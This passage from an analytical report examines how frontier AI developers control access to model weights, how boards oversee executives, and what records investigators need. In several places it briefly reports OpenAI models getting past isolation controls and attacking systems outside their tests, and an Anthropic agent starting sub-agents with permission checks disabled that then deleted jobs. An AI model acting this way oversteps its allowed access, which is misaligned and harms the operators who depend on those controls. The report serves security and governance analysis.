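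This doesn't mean that the rules are weak on basic controls, because a count doesn't measure how strict the obligations are. The code's whole list of security measures, including the register of copies and the six-monthly reviews, counts as one obligation, the same as a requirement to notify the Commission about a document. If each item in the security appendix were counted separately, access would be one of the largest categories in the code.

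Some requirements about testing are no more demanding than those about access. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it secures its weights. The European code is stricter on both, mainly because it specifies more of what developers must do. For example, a signatory's risk levels must be measurable and must include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached, according to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

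### What the developers promise

Since SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely so heavily on the developers' own frameworks, the strength of these laws depends on what the frameworks say. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of such policies in 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published policies, and counted how many of them contained each of nine common elements:

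| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse of released models | 12 |
| Accountability, meaning internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| When and how often to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
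| Testing that brings out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Naver, a South Korean company, had the only policy without a commitment on weight security. Weight security and accountability are more common in these policies than most of the testing elements, which suggests that developers have not overlooked basic controls. Record keeping is not one of the nine elements, which METR chose because they were common, but a policy could still mention logs.

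However, including an element is easy, and the commitments vary a lot in strength. OpenAI's policy requires effective safeguards before the release of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and appropriate security controls during its development. An internal safety group also reviews and approves the descriptions of possible harms behind OpenAI's thresholds, so at least one step has a separate approver. Amazon's policy makes the development team responsible for applying safeguards. That team may be under pressure to release the model, although others at the company may check its work. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

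Many of the policies also call for stricter security as models become more dangerous. This is a sensible way to decide how much to spend on keeping out foreign intelligence services, and RAND, a research institute, has drawn up a scale of security levels for this purpose. It makes less sense for the most basic controls. Requiring a second person to approve any copying of the weights costs little, and a company that introduces the rule only once a model is dangerous will have to find out who copied the weights of earlier models.

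SB 53 may weaken these promises over time. A large developer can be fined for not following its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. The law does require the developer to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, which could make removing a strong commitment embarrassing. But a developer that wrote only that it "may" restrict access has no strong commitment to remove, and the attorney general would have very little to enforce.

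## Who can reach the model weights?

A developer can't restrict access to its weights if it doesn't know how many copies it has. Developers save versions of a frontier model during training, run it in several data centres to serve customers, and keep backups. Researchers may also have made retrained or compressed variants that are nearly as valuable as the original.

### Controlling access in seven steps

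Each step depends on the ones before it. At each step, an inspector would need evidence that managers couldn't have written just for the inspection.

1. List every copy of the weights, with its location, its purpose and the person responsible for it. Some developers have kept weights on researchers' own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. An inspector would ask for the list and check that the copies on it exist, then search a random selection of machines for copies that aren't on it.

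2. List every person and program that can read each copy. An administrator who can't read the weights today may be able to grant that permission to their own account tomorrow, so administrators belong on the list. So do AI agents. In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company describes how its own models, during security tests, got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. The inspector should get this list directly from the access system, because a manager's spreadsheet may leave out permissions that people hold through a group.

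3. Apply least privilege by removing everyone whose work doesn't require the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them or letting a thief in. If 500 people have access, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If 20 people have access, it is about 2%. The 0.1% is invented, and real people are not equally risky, but the number of people clearly matters. An inspector would pick names from the list and ask which current task needs the access.

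4. Require two people for any export, meaning any copy that leaves the approved machines. The software should refuse to send the file until the second person agrees, and that person shouldn't report to the first. An inspector could ask an engineer to try exporting a harmless test file without approval. The inspector should also ask how the company exports weights in an emergency, since that procedure may bypass the second person.

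5. Log each access, including who or what read the weights, from which machine, and how much data left it. Servers that answer customers read the weights constantly, so the log has to distinguish this from copying. An inspector would choose some exports from the log and ask for their approvals, then choose some approvals and look for the matching log entries. This test is only as good as the log, which somebody may be able to edit.

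6. Remove leavers and contractors promptly, along with employees who move to other work. Closing an account may not be enough, because a program can hold a key that keeps working after its owner has left. Contractors' access should expire automatically unless someone renews it. Here the inspector would compare the personnel department's departure dates with the dates on which access ended.

7. Review the whole list regularly, as the European code asks its signatories to do at least every six months. An inspector would want to see whom each review removed. If a list of 400 people has gone through six reviews without losing a name, the reviewers are probably just approving it.

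Anthropic has at least some of these controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security partly as a defence against the company's own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that document by the security blog ai.rud.is, lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access, hardware security keys, limits on where the company may store the weights in the cloud, and central monitoring for unusual activity. People with privileged cloud accounts have to prove their identity again every hour.

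This is evidence against the view that developers neglect basic controls, though it mostly shows that the controls exist. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the two-person rule has exceptions. The ten controls also don't include revoking access when people leave or reviewing permissions, although Anthropic may well do both.

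Access by programs seems harder to track than access by people. In an incident Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake and has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. A list of people with access to the cluster would have included the employee but not these agents.

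### RAND's five security levels

How strong the controls need to be depends on who might attack. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out RAND's scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each one would be for different attackers, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive was a co-author. The scale has five levels:

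| Level | Attacker it should stop | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist tries passwords that leaked from another website |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | A lone hacker spends some weeks on whichever company has left a gap |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A gang plans a theft for months, or an angry employee copies the files |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | An intelligence service has the developer on its list of targets |
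| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A major power is willing to spend years on getting one model |

An employee acting alone is a level 3 threat. One working for a foreign intelligence service is more dangerous because the service can supply tools and training, so a developer at level 3 may still be vulnerable to insiders.

The seven steps help at every level but are not enough for the higher ones. Two-person approval, for example, doesn't stop an attacker who has found an unknown flaw in the approval software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

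### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) is more definite, placing both companies below level 3.

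Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outside reviewer can look for exposed servers and talk to former staff but can't try to export a test file. But the lack of access could have hidden bad practices as easily as good ones, so it makes the rating less certain without showing that the rating is too low.

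The objection also matters much less for state attackers than for criminals, because Anthropic agrees that it couldn't reliably stop a state. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August report that its protections are meant for criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown flaws, out of scope. It added that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether Anthropic has fully reached level 3. (Anthropic calls these protections "ASL-3", but that is a level on its own scale for AI safety and doesn't correspond to RAND's level 3.)

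Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and better AI models help attackers too. Stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes its models harder to misuse in other ways.

There is less information about OpenAI. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, but that could be true at almost any level on the scale.

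A rating of level 3 or just below is poor evidence that basic controls are weak. A company could have short access lists, strict approvals and prompt removal of access and still be breached by a major intelligence service, as many well-run organisations probably would be. The rating would be more informative if the reviewers had published what they found on each of the 38 kinds of attack.

### Access to a model, code, plans or weights

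News reports about security at AI companies often use "access" for very different things:

| What someone can reach | What they can do with it | Case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through the developer's servers | Send it requests until the developer cuts them off | Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Code | Learn how the developer builds and runs its models, and look for security flaws | OpenAI's shared code repository |
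| Plans and conversations | Learn what the developer intends to do | A recorder hidden at OpenAI |
| The weights | Run the model without the developer's safeguards, retrain it and pass on copies | None of the three |

**Mythos Preview.** In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released publicly because the model was so good at hacking. A handful of people in a private online chat soon gained access too. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using information leaked in an earlier breach at another company, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They reportedly didn't use it for attacks. Anthropic had revoked the group's access by late April, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin from California's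 cybersecurity centre.

In August Anthropic gave a different account of what appears to be the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key that let them send requests to several models, including this one. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but they had been able to use the model for about two weeks. The company found that they had not reached the weights or any customer data.

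This is a failure of least privilege and of control over contractors. Data labelers presumably had no need for the company's most restricted model. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had legitimate access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". As in the calculation above, a leak becomes more likely as more people have access. But this leak was much easier to remedy than a theft of weights would have been, because Anthropic only had to disable the key.

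Someone without access to a model's weights can still capture part of its value through a distillation attack, which involves collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. The new model may be much worse than the original. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk skills such as hacking.

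**OpenAI's code.** Five people told Reuters that employees had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about lax security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). They said that the company stored most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

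OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the shared repository doesn't contain all its code, the critical details of its models, or the weights. If that's right, the warnings are evidence that OpenAI applied least privilege poorly to its code, but they are little evidence about the weights. Still, code often shows where valuable files are and which programs can open them, so access to it can help someone plan a theft.

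Outsiders had also reached the repository. In September, the security startup Hacktron started from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum and got there in less than 72 hours. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that the researchers took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and used an employee's coding agent, which already had access to the repository. They proposed one harmless change and stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go. An inspector who checked only human accounts would have missed this route.

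In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

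Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. That seems right for the search tool. An engineer's access to documents about executives' travel should depend on the engineer's job, even if one tool can search everything. An access list would not have stopped the recorder, though, because employees have to be able to enter meeting rooms. The company found the recorder, and a surveillance camera had filmed the engineer near it.

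Plans and know-how are generally harder to protect than weights, which a developer can keep on a small number of guarded machines. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it.

Developers have tightened their defences against spies. OpenAI has installed turnstiles, and Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to watch for insider threats, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to it for jobs and that it expected more to do so.

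### How weights differ from FTX's private keys

A thief can steal a developer's model weights, like FTX's private keys, just by copying files, and a developer could be as careless with its weights as FTX was with its keys.

Cryptocurrency keys and model weights differ most after a theft. A thief has to move the currency to profit from a stolen key, so investigators can follow the money on the public ledger and sometimes recover it. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out unless the copy turns up or the transfer appears in the logs.

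A cryptocurrency owner who merely suspects that someone has copied a key can move the currency to an account with a new key, which makes the old key worthless. A developer can't do the same with stolen model weights. It can change every password and withdraw the model from sale, but the thief's copy will still work. Even if the police seize one copy, nobody can be sure that there isn't another. A developer that discovers the theft a year later can warn others and improve its security, but it can't undo the loss.

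Weights are also harder to secure than a cryptocurrency exchange's keys. A careful exchange can keep most of its keys offline because it seldom needs them, but a developer's servers need the weights all day.

On the other hand, weights are much larger than keys. A typical private key fits into 64 characters, which a thief can photograph or write down. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, copying them out over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than 18 days, which gives its security staff time to notice. The developer can tolerate this limit because the answers it sends to customers are mostly text and take up little space. Anthropic includes such a limit among its ten controls. The limit wouldn't stop someone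 from walking out with a disk, and a thief who compressed the weights or used several routes would need less time.

A thief also needs expensive computers to run a frontier model, whereas anyone can spend stolen cryptocurrency. That requirement protects the weights from most petty criminals but hardly at all from a state or a large company.

### Does tighter access slow research?

Some people in the industry think security and speed directly conflict. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. The same Reuters story in AsiaOne cites one source as saying that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure.

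Executives can also dismiss warnings to meet deadlines. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised warnings before OpenAI's models attacked outside systems, and that executives dismissed them, saying the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The incident concerned the isolation of models, not the theft of weights, but a request to slow down and restrict access could easily be refused for the same reason.

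The time researchers would lose to tighter access depends on the control. Suppose a developer has 300 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, or 12,000 hours altogether. They make 50 requests a week to copy weights, and someone waits three hours for each approval. The waiting adds up to 150 hours, a little over 1% of the total, and the loss is smaller if people do other work in the meantime. If the developer instead moved all its research to an isolated network, with no internet and no outside software, and everyone worked 15% more slowly, it would lose 1,800 hours a week, twelve times as much.

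That kind of isolation is closer to what levels 4 and 5 might demand, so the argument about speed is serious there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* itself calls for standards that preserve productivity as far as possible. The argument about speed is weak against the seven steps, because removing a former contractor's access slows nobody down and most researchers can send requests to a model without being able to copy it.

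Some research needs more than that. People who study how a model works internally have to read the numbers inside it as it runs, and many of them are trying to make models safer. If approval takes a week, they may give up on useful experiments or find a way around the control. A developer could let them run their tools on guarded machines that return results but don't release the weights. This takes engineering work, and the tools will sometimes be slower or more awkward to use than they would be on a private copy of the model.

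Competition makes it harder for any one company to accept a delay to protect its weights. The delay hurts only the developer, while much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more to protect themselves and should be required to. A common requirement wouldn't put any developer at a disadvantage to rivals under the same law, but it also wouldn't slow down competitors in other countries.

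## Can the board see what management is doing, and stop it?

Controls on the weights last only as long as senior executives respect them. If a chief executive wants to suspend one to meet a launch date, the board of directors is usually the only body inside the company that can refuse. Suppose the chief executive suspends the rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights. To restore it, the directors need four things:

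1. Information that management doesn't filter. Someone other than the chief executive, such as the head of security or internal audit, has to tell them about the suspension.
2. Expertise. They have to understand that restoring the rule next month won't undo a copy made this week.
3. Legal power. They need the votes to order the rule restored, and to dismiss a chief executive who refuses.
4. The practical ability to use that power. If most of the engineers would resign in protest, the directors may back down even though they are entitled to win.

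A board can have some of these without the others. Enron's directors had ample legal power, but they reviewed Fastow's deals too superficially to learn much.

### The Caremark duty

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to keep themselves informed. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose staff had paid doctors for referring patients. As Delaware's Supreme Court restated the duty in 2006, directors break it if they make no attempt to set up a system that reports problems to them, or if they have such a system and deliberately ignore it. Either way, shareholders have to show not just carelessness but bad faith, which means roughly that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

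The judge in the original case thought this might be the hardest claim in company law for a shareholder to win. Courts dismiss most such claims before trial, and most of the others settle, often with insurers paying. Boeing's directors settled one for $237.5 million after two Boeing planes crashed.

The case most relevant to AI developers is a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, a company that makes only ice cream. In 2015 three people died after eating Blue Bell products contaminated with listeria. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in 2019 because the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure that required managers to report on it. The security of model weights is arguably as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to Blue Bell, so a board that never discussed it would be taking a real legal risk.

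However, a board that received one slide on the subject every quarter, and didn't understand it, would probably be safe from liability. The Caremark duty gives directors a reason to set up a reporting channel, but much less reason to ask what the channel leaves out.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had almost complete legal power and still lost. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the company's business and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the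 board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified in 2026 that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, the Daily Journal reported. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. In a 2024 interview, she had said that Altman didn't tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 until the crisis, also testified that there were concerns about his truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both women lost their seats in the dispute and testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so neither the witnesses nor the setting was neutral. But whether managers told the board about ChatGPT before the launch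 is a matter of fact, and Toner seems unlikely to have invented her account under oath.

OpenAI's board lacked information for a long time and, once it voted to dismiss Altman, lacked the practical ability to make the decision last. It had not won over the staff or Microsoft beforehand, and it gave the public few reasons. The problem was not a lack of expertise, since OpenAI's chief scientist was one of the directors who voted for the dismissal. Some witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice, but experts interviewed by the legal journalist Dorothy Atkins for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

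### What the law firm's review found

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and that in March 2024 the committee unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Altman rejoined the board.

According to OpenAI's short published summary of the findings, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require them to remove him. OpenAI has not published a full report, and it is unclear whether WilmerHale ever wrote one.

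Without a full report, outsiders can't check the conclusion. Powers's report on Enron named transactions, amounts and the people who approved them. The OpenAI summary doesn't list the statements the directors distrusted or establish whether those statements were true. A breakdown in trust could mean a chief executive misled his board, or that the board misjudged an honest chief executive, and the two cases need opposite remedies. The directors who commissioned the review had also joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

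The dispute was about trust and not safety, but this isn't very reassuring, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either.

### What has changed at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker describes these powers and quotes several experts who doubt they will be enough.

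The committee has strong legal power, but it has to step in to use it. By default, an internal group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. So the committee has to learn about a problem in time to intervene. Some information does reach OpenAI's board. Employees reportedly warned it about lax security, and the difficulty in that case may have been getting the directors to act.

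Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board but has no vote there. Both are AI researchers, so the foundation has technical expertise.

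None of these changes addresses why the old board lost. The foundation could still dismiss Altman, but if his staff threatened to leave again, it might have to take him back.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with different voting rights for different groups. The prospectus it filed that October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock. The main terms were the same in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed two days before trading began.

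| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
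| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general vote fills the other three. If every public shareholder voted against a founder's candidate for one of those three seats, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%.

The seven co-founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote the Class F share (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the founders have remained at the company for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). After that, directors would serve staggered three-year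 terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder but also slows the replacement of a bad board.

The trust is supposed to be independent, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 one of its five seats was empty. The four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, though the trustees could fill the empty seat with an AI safety specialist.

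The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It acts mainly by choosing directors. However, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the rules in force shortly before the share sale, says the company must notify the trust before certain steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. This could alert the trustees to a planned transfer of the weights, but it wouldn't help if an executive copied them without telling anyone.

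The trust's power to choose most of the directors also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it is listed, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. An executive therefore helps to choose candidates for the board that oversees her and her brother. The trust limits the damage this could do because it has the final say on four seats. The audit committee isn't covered by the exemption and must still be independent.

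### Who could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive?

A board normally needs only a simple majority to dismiss a chief executive, so the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei even if the other three objected. The founders could not vote those four off the board. Amodei would probably remain a director, because the founders control three seats through the Class F share.

In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom an earlier group of investors had elected. In a tie on an ordinary question, such as whether to delay a release, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote. He would not have had that vote if he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a decision about his own job, but the trust's directors would still have needed a fourth vote to dismiss him.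 The trustees could have supplied one by filling the empty seat, which had been vacant since May.

It is less clear who could overrule the trust. When Anthropic first described the trust, it said that large enough shareholder majorities could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Before the share sale, the company's certificate of incorporation contained no such mechanism, so loops assumed it was in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also called the trust opaque because nobody had disclosed its rules. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them.

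This makes the trust weaker than its four seats suggest. If the board dismissed Amodei and the staff reacted as OpenAI's did in 2023, the founders and employees who opposed the decision would be the same two groups that together could override the trust. The employees might only have to vote, rather than threaten to resign as OpenAI's did.

On the other hand, the founders can't overrule the trust on their own, and employees might side with the trustees if they thought the founders had abandoned the company's mission. It is also reasonable to have some way of correcting the trust. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board after Unilever bought it, and Unilever couldn't easily remove the members even when their decisions hurt the parent company. Fried, a critic of such arrangements, told Fortune that these people "could do whatever they wanted". Trustees who choose their own successors could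 also make harmful decisions and be hard to remove.

**Release decisions.** Dismissing a chief executive is drastic, so a board also needs milder powers for everyday use. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither comes from AI research, though Narasimhan has useful experience running a company that has to prove its products safe before selling them. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board about releasing a dangerous model. The directors' votes matter much less if management can release a model first and inform them later.

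### Meta, Google and SpaceX

Founders have more direct control at three of Anthropic's competitors. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. In 2025 Elon Musk held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes in SpaceX, which has since bought xAI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

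| Company | Who controls the election of most directors | What would happen if the board dismissed the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation could reverse the decision by replacing the directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders could not reverse it without overruling the trust |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | They could reverse it, but neither of them is the chief executive |
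| Meta | Zuckerberg, the chief executive | He could replace the directors and return |
| SpaceX | Musk, the chief executive | He could replace the directors and return |

On paper, the boards of Meta and SpaceX are the weakest. They can advise and question each company's chief executive, but he can outvote anyone who tries to remove him or the directors. Shareholders can still sue. Meta's shareholders brought a Caremark claim against Zuckerberg and other directors over the company's handling of users' data, and the case settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's Caremark rulings don't bind its directors.

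Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet and has no independent board of its own. It has internal safety councils, but their members work for the company. Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars, which limits the time they can give to the security of one unit's models. In 2025, Alphabet settled a shareholder suit over antitrust law by agreeing to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to set up a board committee for it. It is unclear whether that committee will ever look at access to model weights.

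### Does founder control protect the mission?

Founders defend their control by arguing that ordinary shareholders would push a company to release models too early. The argument has some force, since OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back within days, before anyone had investigated the old board's complaints. Anthropic's prospectus calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should make them care less about the share price, although the remaining 20% is worth a fortune.

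Founder control also hasn't stopped companies from doing well for their shareholders. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's data on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock did about 19 percentage points better than comparable stocks over their first three years, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. But the difference may arise because investors let the founders of the most promising companies demand more votes, and share prices don't measure whether a company protects its model weights.

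The evidence against this defence is that dominant executives are common in failures, both among the OCC's failed banks and in the SEC's accounting fraud cases. This is suggestive, but many successful companies also have dominant founders. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, and presumably most of those 15 will not fail.

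A leader can also dominate a company without special shares. The leaders of Enron and WorldCom didn't hold a majority of the votes, and their boards could have dismissed them at any time. One vote per share would not have helped much at either company, because the directors didn't know what was going on or didn't ask. At FTX, by contrast, Bankman-Fried had the ownership, the top job and control over what everyone else found out.

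The defence of founder control justifies protecting founders from investors, but not from the board. Anthropic partly separates the two protections. Its founders can outvote public shareholders, but directors they didn't choose can dismiss the chief executive. Meta and SpaceX each give one man both protections. If either man decides to put off security work until after a launch, no vote inside his company can overrule him.

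Any of these companies could keep its directors better informed without taking votes from the founders. For example, its board could see the list of people who can copy the weights, talk to the head of security without other executives in the room, and require management to report within a day every exception to the two-person rule. A founder who wanted votes only to resist investors would have little reason to object.

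## Would the records show what happened?

Directors can review exceptions to the two-person rule only if somebody records them. An investigator who arrives months after a theft or an accident depends on records even more, because by then people have forgotten details, left the company or found reasons to keep quiet. At an AI developer, the investigator would need at least these:

| Record | Question it answers |
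|---|---|
| Training runs and copies of the weights | Which versions of the model existed, and where was each copy? |
| Access logs | Which people and programs read or copied the weights, and when? |
| Test results tied to exact model versions | Did the company test the model that it released? |
| Release decisions, with approvers and dissent | Who decided, what did they know, and who objected? |
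| Incidents | When did someone first notice the problem, whom did they tell, and what did the company do? |

A developer can easily attach test results to the wrong model. Suppose it tests a model on Monday, trains it for two more days and releases it on Friday under the same name. Monday's results may not hold for the released version. Recording a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, prevents this confusion, because changing a single number in the weights produces a different code. If the test report and the release record contain the same hash, they concern the same weights.

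The record also needs the test settings, because the same weights can behave very differently with other instructions and safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a hacking test, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

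Minutes of a release decision should name the people who objected and give their reasons. Otherwise an investigator can learn that the company released the model but not whether it ignored a warning. The published summary of the OpenAI board review similarly leaves out the statements that the directors distrusted.

Outside checkers ask for more than the five records in the table. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to interview staff and see how a company trains its models and allocates its computing power. Interviews are useful because a log can show that someone approved a copy at two in the morning but seldom shows why. METR also wants complete transcripts of what the models did and the chance to rerun the models in similar situations, according to The Decoder.

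### What makes a record trustworthy

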